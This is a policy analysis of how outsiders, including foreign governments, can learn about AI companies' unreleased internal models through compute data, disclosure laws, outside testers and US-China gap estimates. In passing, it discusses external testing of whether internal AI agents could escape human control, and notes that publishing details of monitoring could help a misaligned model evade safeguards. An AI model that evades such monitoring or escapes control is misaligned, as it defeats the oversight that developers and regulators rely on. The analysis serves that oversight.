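A company can change which models it works on while its total computing stays almost constant, as OpenAI's records from August show. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. The next week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so a foreign agency reading the electricity meters would have had almost no sign of the change. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of computing, the company will naturally find others.

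Computing capacity limits what a developer can do. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents cannot do a training run that needs 2 million for the same period. But this limit rules out little, because Epoch AI calculates that 1 million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The limit is even looser for a government that can requisition chips, because Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing.

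The limit is even weaker evidence of a model's quality, because a developer with better training methods can get a stronger model from the same chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic had about a third less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so an analyst who ranked the two companies by their chips would have put OpenAI ahead. But less than two months later, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, which one Anthropic researcher thought competitors would need at least six months to match.

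## What disclosure laws and outside testers reveal

Chip counts and power use show how much computing power a developer has, but only people with access to its records or models can say what it has built. California and the European Union now require large developers to report some of this information to officials, and New York soon will. Several companies have also let outside testers use unreleased models. Little of what these officials and testers learn reaches foreign governments.

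### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

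The California and New York laws both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on companies that have trained or started training such a model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can therefore have duties before it releases anything.

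However, both laws define "deploy" as giving a third party access to a model. Only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model must it publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. For a model that stays internal, the public gets only the company's general safety framework, which must describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally" and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

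State officials receive more than the public does. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to send the same kind of summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

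| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Regular reporting | Summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Same summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Safety framework, plus a detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market |
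| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The quarterly summaries concern catastrophic risk, which both states define narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A summary might barely mention a model that is far ahead in mathematics. Neither law requires the summary to include test scores, the names of internal models or the dates when staff began using them.

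Quarterly summaries are also slow compared with the recent time between a model's first internal use and its release. Suppose a company reports every 90 days and starts using a new model internally on a random day. If the model stays internal for 42 days, as Mythos Preview did before its limited release, the chance that a summary falls due in that time is 42/90, or 47%. If it stays internal for 14 days, the chance is 16%. The state would often learn about a model from its release, so the summaries matter most for models that a company keeps internal for many months or never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

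Both laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the quarterly summaries. The New York law expressly lets its office send the summaries to "other governmental entities", so federal agencies may find it easier to get them from New York.

A company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can be fined up to $1 million in California. New York has the same limit for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter. Losing customers and political support after being caught in a lie could hurt it far more.

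The state laws may not remain in force in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Whether EU law covers purely internal use

The European Union imposes its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk when the developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties.

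A Model Report under the code would give the AI Office more information than the American summaries give state officials. It describes how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. Pistillo points out that it also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. American companies that sell models in Europe have to report this to a foreign authority, but no rival state can demand the same of them.

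It is unclear whether these duties apply to a model that a company never offers to anyone else, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act covers providers "putting into service" an AI system, which it defines to include supplying the system for their "own use in the Union". The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of a model placed on the market. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in working use, because companies connect them to tools and infrastructure.

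The opposing argument relies on three exemptions. Recital 97 excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as they do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system enters service. A company could claim all three for a model that only helps its own researchers.

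Pistillo reads the exemptions narrowly, so that Article 2(8) stops applying when internal deployment begins and Article 2(6) covers only models built solely for science. Kwon and Casper similarly argue that speeding up the development of commercial models counts as product research. The narrow reading seems better for a model like Model 2, which generated training data at a company that sells models, but Pistillo still considered the question open in May 2026.

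A company might also avoid the question by keeping a model out of Europe. Access for staff in a European office could count as use "in the Union", but use only in California might not. Pistillo notes that the phrase's meaning is unsettled.

The answer also affects how much detail the AI Office receives. Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal models, the office mainly gets the safety framework, which describes procedures at a high level, because a company owes a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. If Recital 97 treats internal models as placed on the market, the company would owe a full report on them too.

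### Chinese rules before release

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so a Chinese developer can use a model internally without filing anything under the measures.

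The assessment deals largely with prohibited content, so even a complete filing might contain little about how well a model writes code or does research. Chinese officials may learn about internal models in other ways, but a foreign government cannot expect to learn of one from a public filing.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules and the two state laws with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

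The scope of the rules is unclear. Under SB 53, for example, a developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that term. The term could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could describe months of heavy use by its engineers as testing.

Assessments also become outdated as a model changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable. But if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything new before the next quarterly summary.

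The last gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without giving them a reason to ask. New York will reduce this problem by requiring large developers to register and to renew every two years, but the register will not list their models.

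The leading American developers are well known, so checking their reports is a bigger problem than identifying them. Both state laws require only summaries, not the underlying test data, and give officials no independent way to verify them. Kwon and Casper observe that nuclear regulators, by contrast, have on-site inspectors with live access to monitoring data. Their paper dates from January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, so it shows what the laws permit but not how companies have used the gaps.

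### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes correct a misleading company report. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

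These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day may know its abilities better than a risk manager does, but would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act.

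SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to reporters, such as those who spoke to Axios in November. Reports made through the protected channels are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. If these channels work well, some warnings that would have appeared in the press will go to officials instead, and foreign governments will see less.

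### What fuller disclosure could contain

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies in much detail what a report should contain, so Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions for developers to answer about their internally deployed models.

| Category | Examples | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tests, relation to public models, share of internal computing | Shows the pace of progress inside the company | Reveals research strategy or a coming model, and may push competitors to speed up |
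| Usage | Tasks, time without human guidance, share of changes to training that an expert reviews | Shows where an accident could do most damage | Exposes private working methods and new uses |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems, attempts to defeat them, alignment tests | Lets outside experts find weaknesses | Could help attackers or a misaligned model evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, staff access, response to incidents | Shows whether the company manages risks responsibly | May embarrass the company or reveal sensitive details about who has access |

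They think companies can limit most of these costs by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted testers in confidence. A company could also delay publishing which model family an internal model belongs to. They recommend a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days.

From their full list, they select four questions that they think offer significant benefits at little risk to companies. One is how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in important areas. A rival government would probably value an honest public answer to this question more than anything else on the list, because it would replace much of the guesswork about a developer's internal lead.

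Charnock and colleagues gave lower priority to the number of internal deployments and how long each had been running. These facts may matter less for safety, but an outsider needs the starting dates to calculate the delay before release. A report meant to reassure people about safety could therefore follow every recommendation and still leave a foreign analyst unable to calculate that delay.

### Outside testers and their terms

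Neither state law requires developers to let outsiders test their models. Both define "deploy" to exclude access for evaluation, so a company can give a tester an unreleased model without publishing a transparency report. The tester's access and right to publish depend on what the company agrees to.

The terms of METR's February to March 2026 exercise are unusually well documented. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This schedule suits the study of unreleased models better than testing in the week before a launch.

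The companies could not veto the final report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication. METR noted the companies' redactions only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or that mattered little, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

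METR had unusually direct access and says it takes no payment for such work, so an outsider can reasonably believe that it saw what it describes. Its report is much weaker evidence about what it omits. Companies could withdraw silently, so readers can infer almost nothing from a company's absence. The public report could have looked the same if six companies had begun the exercise and two had left after awkward findings.

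These terms are a bigger problem for a foreign government than for METR, which wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. A government comparing developers would want the rankings that METR avoided. It would also have to trust each company to say which of its models was most capable. The answer can change quickly. For example, Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview eight days into METR's four-week assessment period.

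METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote itself. It read an unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026). A foreign reader could then rely on METR rather than Anthropic to judge whether the redacted passages mattered.

A second review, by METR (2026), was more critical. It found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers can see that something is missing when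 a passage is visibly redacted, but they may not notice evidence that the company never included.

METR ran a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It separately assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

### What reaches a foreign government

A foreign government's access depends on its legal powers and its relations with the developer's home country.

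| Information | European Union | Allied state with a testing agreement | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York risk summaries | Only if officials share them | Only if officials share them | Only through theft or a leak |
| Model Reports under the EU code | Received directly by the AI Office | Only if officials share them | Only through theft or a leak |
| Tests before release | Depends on the company | Possible | Very unlikely |
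| Public frameworks, risk reports and testers' reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first annual report on critical safety incidents from California's Office of Emergency Services to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the information to be anonymised and aggregated, and does not require the office to include the quarterly summaries. A foreign reader of the published report might learn that incidents occurred, but probably not which company's model was involved.

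Britain has had better access than most foreign governments because its AI Security Institute tests some American models before release. American policy could restrict this. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, even close allies could lose this early access.

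### Whether more disclosure would help rivals

Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure lets governments and independent experts notice dangerous capabilities earlier, encourages safer practices, and creates a record that others can use to check a company's later claims. Public reports also help allies, and legislators who have no right to see confidential filings. Without such reports, a foreign government has to rely on rumours, which may cause it to overestimate a developer's lead and accelerate its own programme.

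But rivals can read the same reports. Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a large shift of computing towards internal models could push competitors to speed up their own automated research, and states might react in the same way. If a report revealed a large internal lead, spies would also know which company was most worth stealing from. Disclosure is also unequal, because China's Interim Measures don't require Chinese developers to report anything comparable about their internal models.

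Confidential filing reduces these dangers but does not remove them. An office that holds summaries from every large developer is an attractive target for hackers. SB 53 restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. Omitting scores and model names from a summary also makes it safer, because there is less to steal.

The risk depends mainly on what a company discloses. Any government could learn from Anthropic's August report that Model 2 existed and was modestly ahead of the company's released models, but not how to build it. Details of training methods or monitoring systems would help a rival much more. If companies published approximate test results and the dates internal use began, but kept methods and safeguards confidential, foreign governments could better estimate the internal lead and rivals would gain fairly little technical help. Publishing this information would be riskier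 if the lead were very large, because its size alone could provoke a race or a theft.

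## Estimating what China and the United States have not released

Most published estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI compare models that anyone can use. A government wants to know how the best models in each country compare, released or not. The difference depends on each country's internal lead, which is how far its developers' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones. A government can add the US internal lead to the public gap and subtract the Chinese one, but there is little evidence about the Chinese lead.

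### The published estimates

Epoch AI uses its capability index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. It finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. The data behind the newer average seem to end in May, so it probably leaves out the strong Chinese models of the summer and autumn.

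A gap in points does not convert neatly into a lag in months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An analyst who had only the points and assumed OpenAI's pace would report about twice the lag that Epoch AI does.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies a rule that anyone can repeat to a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights and 93 days before Raschka's calculation. The second figure grows by a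 day each day, with no change in either model, until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Closed models improve in steps, which makes this rule sensitive to small differences in score. With Epoch AI's scores, the rule gives the Chinese model GLM-5.1 a lag of 243 days, because GPT-5 had scored very slightly higher in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 1.7 points higher. GPT-5 had not reached that score, but Gemini 3 Pro had, 153 days earlier. The 1.7-point difference, which is well within the error of either score, shortened the lag by three months. Both lags are longer than Epoch AI's four-month average, so Epoch AI must match models differently or include some with shorter lags.

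The choice of tests affects the estimate as much as the rule does. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used another Artificial Analysis index and estimated a lag of 3.4 months around June 2026.

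The accepted estimate of the American lead can change quickly, as two estimates from July show. On 15 July Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the United States led by six to nine months, which was "kind of an average if you look at models" (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He said the lead could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. A week later, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" because Moonshot and Alibaba had released new models. Both articles appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

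Raschka's figures do not support a lag of "weeks". Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, was about 85 days behind when Moonshot unveiled it and 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

Chhabra gave no method for the estimate of six to nine months and, as an Anthropic executive, may have been thinking of the company's unreleased models. The estimate is two to five months longer than Epoch AI's four months. That difference is close to the one to four months that known dates support for Anthropic's internal lead, though this may be a coincidence. Anthropic was also campaigning against distillation and for tighter export controls, so the claim about a lost lead of up to 18 months deserves more caution than the estimate of the current lead.

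In late November several outlets reported that Chinese models could fall further behind. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. The number probably comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the lag was three to six months and could grow to nine if American companies stopped distillation completely. That has not happened, so the nine-month figure is a forecast rather than an estimate of the present lag.

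| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | About June 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 3.4 months |
| Chhabra, quoted by Seth | 15 July 2026 | Not stated | 6 to 9 months |
| Chow | 22 July 2026 | Newly released models | "Weeks" |
| DeepSeek researchers, quoted by Cornelißen | October 2026 | Not stated | 3 to 6 months, or 9 without distillation |
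| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 93 days |

### Why open against closed is an imperfect substitute

Epoch AI and Raschka did not set out to compare countries, so their results describe China and the United States only while the best open-weight model is Chinese, the best closed model is American, and no closed Chinese model is better than the open ones.

This was not the case in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind another American company's model. American companies still publish weights. Their best open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind by Raschka's rule, so the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of it.

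The substitute worked fairly well in spring 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a service, had scored 149.1 a few weeks earlier. The substitute became less reliable in mid-November, when, according to Bloomberg, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivalled American models. If Qwen4-Max is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparing open with closed models now overstates China's lag.

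Dating a model from the release of its weights also makes China look slower. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Customers could therefore use it 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, rather than the 64 days Raschka counted. On Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, two points above Fable 5.1 and three below Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

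### Adding the internal leads

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. To allow for that, an analyst can count upwards from the best public Chinese model. The public gap leads up to the best public American model, and the American internal lead continues up to the best model inside an American company. The best model inside a Chinese company is also above the starting point, by the Chinese internal lead. The distance between the two internal models is therefore

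true gap = public gap + leader's internal lead − follower's internal lead

with everything in months of progress on the same date. In the two examples below, the public gap is Epoch AI's four months and the internal leads are invented.

| | Public gap | US internal lead | Chinese internal lead | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| Second example | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months | 1 month |

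An observer who tested only public models could not tell whether the United States was seven months ahead of China or barely ahead.

The formula also shows why the public gap can change overnight. Suppose the American company in the first example releases its best model. The public gap rises to eight months, the American internal lead falls to zero, and the true gap is still seven. A Chinese release shrinks the public gap, again without changing the true gap. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, two days after Chhabra gave the estimate, and must already have had the model by then. Much of the shrinking lead Chow described was outsiders learning about a model that already existed.

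A country's internal lead is the gap between the best public model and the best internal model from any of its companies, and the two models may belong to different companies. Suppose American models gain two points a month. Company X has a public model at 100 and an internal one at 104, while company Y has a public model at 96 and an internal one at 110. Company X's lead is two months and company Y's is seven, but the country's is (110 − 100) ÷ 2, or five months. Studying only company X, which has the best public model, would reveal just two of those five months.

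The calculation also requires a month of progress to represent the same gain in capability in both countries. If Chinese models gain one point a month and American models gain two, a Chinese internal lead of five months equals only two and a half months at the American pace. The true gap in the second example would then be three and a half months instead of one.

Each term counts equally in the formula, so the one with the widest range affects the result most. The table starts from a public gap of four months, an American lead of three months and a Chinese lead of two months, which give a true gap of five months. It then varies one term at a time.

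| Term | Range | True gap if only this term varies |
|---|---|---|
| Public gap | 3 to 6 months | 4 to 7 months |
| US internal lead | 1 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Chinese internal lead | 0 to 5 months | 2 to 7 months |

The range for the public gap comes from the DeepSeek researchers, and the American range is the one for Anthropic. The Chinese range is a guess, because Chinese developers have published almost nothing that could be used to calculate it. Private tests could widen the range for the public gap further. Anyone with access to the public models can run more tests to narrow it again, but those tests will not reveal the Chinese internal lead.

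The formula gives a rough test of the claim that China is secretly ahead. With a public gap of four months, China's best internal model would have to be more than five months ahead of its best public one if the best internal American model is one month ahead of the best public American one. If that American lead is four months, the Chinese lead would have to be more than eight.

Each government presumably knows more about its own companies than about the other country's. Washington's largest unknown is therefore how far Chinese companies' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones. Beijing's is the same gap at American companies, which publish a good deal about it.

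### What American companies reveal

A Chinese analyst can use Anthropic's disclosures about Model 2 and Mythos Preview to estimate a range for the American term, but employees' accounts in November suggest that the range's upper limit, four months, may now be too low.

Chinese journalists follow such news closely. 凤凰网 quickly retold the Axios article, and a month earlier *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) had discussed OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation and the latest index scores of American models. Officials in Beijing can read the original reports themselves, so they probably have a better estimate of the American internal lead than Washington can get of the Chinese one from public sources.

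### Signs of unreleased Chinese models

China's Interim Measures do not require companies to report models that they use only internally, so evidence has to come from release dates, leaks and how companies train their models.

Moonshot publishes weights quickly. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 ten days after unveiling the model. Such intervals leave out the time a developer's staff spent using a model before the public heard of it. Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max, but that model is not hidden either, because customers can test it.

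Distillation gives a better limit on a model's age at release. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model launched on 17 October both benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so Chinese labs could not have distilled the public version before then. If the story is right, the finished Kimi K3.1 Pro was at most 52 days old when Moonshot began selling it on 23 October.

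Moonshot disputes that distillation explains its progress. According to 佘, the company had earlier replied that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. 佘 calls Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot built it after American companies had strengthened their defences. Reuters reported the distillation of GPT-6 Astra three days after 佘's article appeared, which weakens the counterexample. Better architecture and distillation could both have contributed to Moonshot's progress.

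The answer affects the formula because a company that relies on American models as teachers can learn only from those it can reach, normally the public ones, so its own internal models are less likely to be far ahead of them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The argument about teachers doesn't cover espionage, because stealing an internal model or its training methods could raise the Chinese internal lead without any American release.

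A lack of flagship releases from Chinese companies has been a poor guide to what they can build. 佘 writes that from late July they released only "Flash" models, which are smaller and cheaper, and that many people began to doubt whether China could keep up. An outsider could have concluded either that the companies were holding back flagship models or that they had failed to build them. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap between the best closed and open models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three.

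The clearest report of an unreleased Chinese model concerns Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the model has roughly 3 trillion parameters and that Zhipu had planned to release it in November. It was still in training, delayed partly by better defences against distillation, and new American restrictions on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

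GLM-5.5 shows that Zhipu has a model larger than its public ones, but not that it has a finished model in reserve. Early versions of GLM-5.5 may already be better than GLM-5.4, but nobody outside Zhipu has published a score for one. Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Delays like these can mislead in either direction, because they widen the public gap but widen the true gap only when the company cannot finish training. A company that withholds a finished model increases its internal lead, so the true gap does not change. The reports about Zhipu and Tencent describe development problems, which suggests that China is falling further behind. But the sources on Zhipu were anonymous, and Chinese companies that want access to American chips have a reason to let Washington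 think its controls are working, or to blame someone else for the delay when they talk to investors.

The shortage of computing power makes a large hidden lead less likely, but it also gives companies a reason to hold models back. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Such a company has few chips to spare for running a stronger model internally, but it may also have too few to offer that model to the public. Publishing the weights partly solves the problem of serving the public, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

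Chinese companies use some chips located abroad. Cornelißen, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Under the American rule of 19 November, anyone shipping American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if that centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule restricts supply, and American officials may also learn from the licence applications where Chinese companies are training models.

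Epoch AI and Raschka score commercial products, and the reports from November quote people who know about companies, so none of this evidence bears on whether the Chinese state or its armed forces have a stronger model. A government can requisition chips and order engineers to stay silent, so such a programme is possible, but that is not evidence that one exists. Better evidence would be chips that the known companies cannot account for, leading researchers who stop publishing, procurement records, or a capability that no public model has. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

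Chinese companies hold models only briefly before release and have had trouble with training, so an internal lead of two months or less is the more plausible assumption for them in December 2026. Combining this with Raschka's three-month public gap and an American internal lead of one to four months gives a true gap of two to seven months. The true gap is therefore more likely to exceed the public one than to fall short of it. A sudden Chinese advance between releases could still make this estimate wrong for a time, as one did in the winter of 2024–25.

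### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. The company said that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that its models had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

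R1 was close to the frontier but not ahead of it. Raschka puts it 130 days behind, which is the time between OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and R1's release on 20 January 2025. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was also smallest around R1's release.

Much about DeepSeek was public beforehand. The Cipher Brief cites admiring 2023 profiles in the Chinese press that described the company's ambition to build general AI and its 1,950-square-metre office. Its home city, Hangzhou, had China's largest subsidy scheme for developers' computing, worth up to 250 million yuan a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis had published several articles on the company, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

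These clues are easier to pick out in hindsight, because many start-ups had ambitious founders and large offices, and the subsidies were open to other developers in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's own publications were much better evidence. In November 2024 it put a preview of R1, called R1-Lite, on its website for anyone to try. In its December technical report on V3, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. Anyone who read that report knew weeks before R1's release that DeepSeek was using a stronger reasoning model internally.

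DeepSeek therefore had an unreleased model, but only for a short time, and it had disclosed that the model existed. The model was still a large advance on V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that V3 was 9.8 months behind closed models, while Raschka's rule puts R1 a little over four months behind. Because the two figures use different indexes and R1-Lite was already public, the difference of more than five months is only a rough upper figure for DeepSeek's internal lead at the time. It does show that the five-month Chinese lead in the second example is not absurd. When a new training method produces a sudden jump, a follower can briefly have a lead of that size even if it releases its models within weeks.

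The surprise came more from neglected public evidence than from secrecy. Observers who assumed that a frontier model needed as much computing as American developers used had little reason to look closely at a hedge fund's side project, and the claimed low cost shocked them at least as much as the model's scores. American intelligence agencies may have known more than officials admitted, since their assessments are classified. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research, but the agencies could also have written warnings that nobody acted on.

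The Cipher Brief recommends that agencies assign more staff to foreign technology and talk more freely with American companies. At the time, analysts had to go through a burdensome approval process before contacting those companies. Both changes would help agencies assess a company like DeepSeek, which published its methods and weights, but would help much less with a Chinese developer that kept its best model on its own servers and described it to no one.

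## What agreements based on observed releases can and cannot verify

A wrong estimate of a rival's unreleased models does more harm to a government once it has agreed to limit its own models. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Pacing means controlling when AI above a given level of capability is created. A government would probably not impose this on its own companies for long unless it could tell whether its rival was doing the same.

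### Four kinds of obligation

Two governments could agree to limit the models their companies release, the capability of any model, the computing used for training, or the use of models to help build their successors. Watching a rival's products is a good way to verify a limit on releases, but a poor way to verify the other three.

| Limit on | What the other party can observe from outside | How internal models alone could break it | Likely first sign of a breach |
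|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Products and published weights | They cannot, because a model that stays internal complies | The release itself |
| Capability | Scores of public models | Staff use a model above the ceiling | A leak, or a result or incident beyond the public models' ability |
| Training | Chip purchases, buildings, power use | A company spreads a run over many sites or records it as small experiments | Missing chips, or an employee's report |
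| Building successors | Almost nothing | Researchers give a permitted model forbidden work | An employee's report, or unexpectedly fast progress months later |

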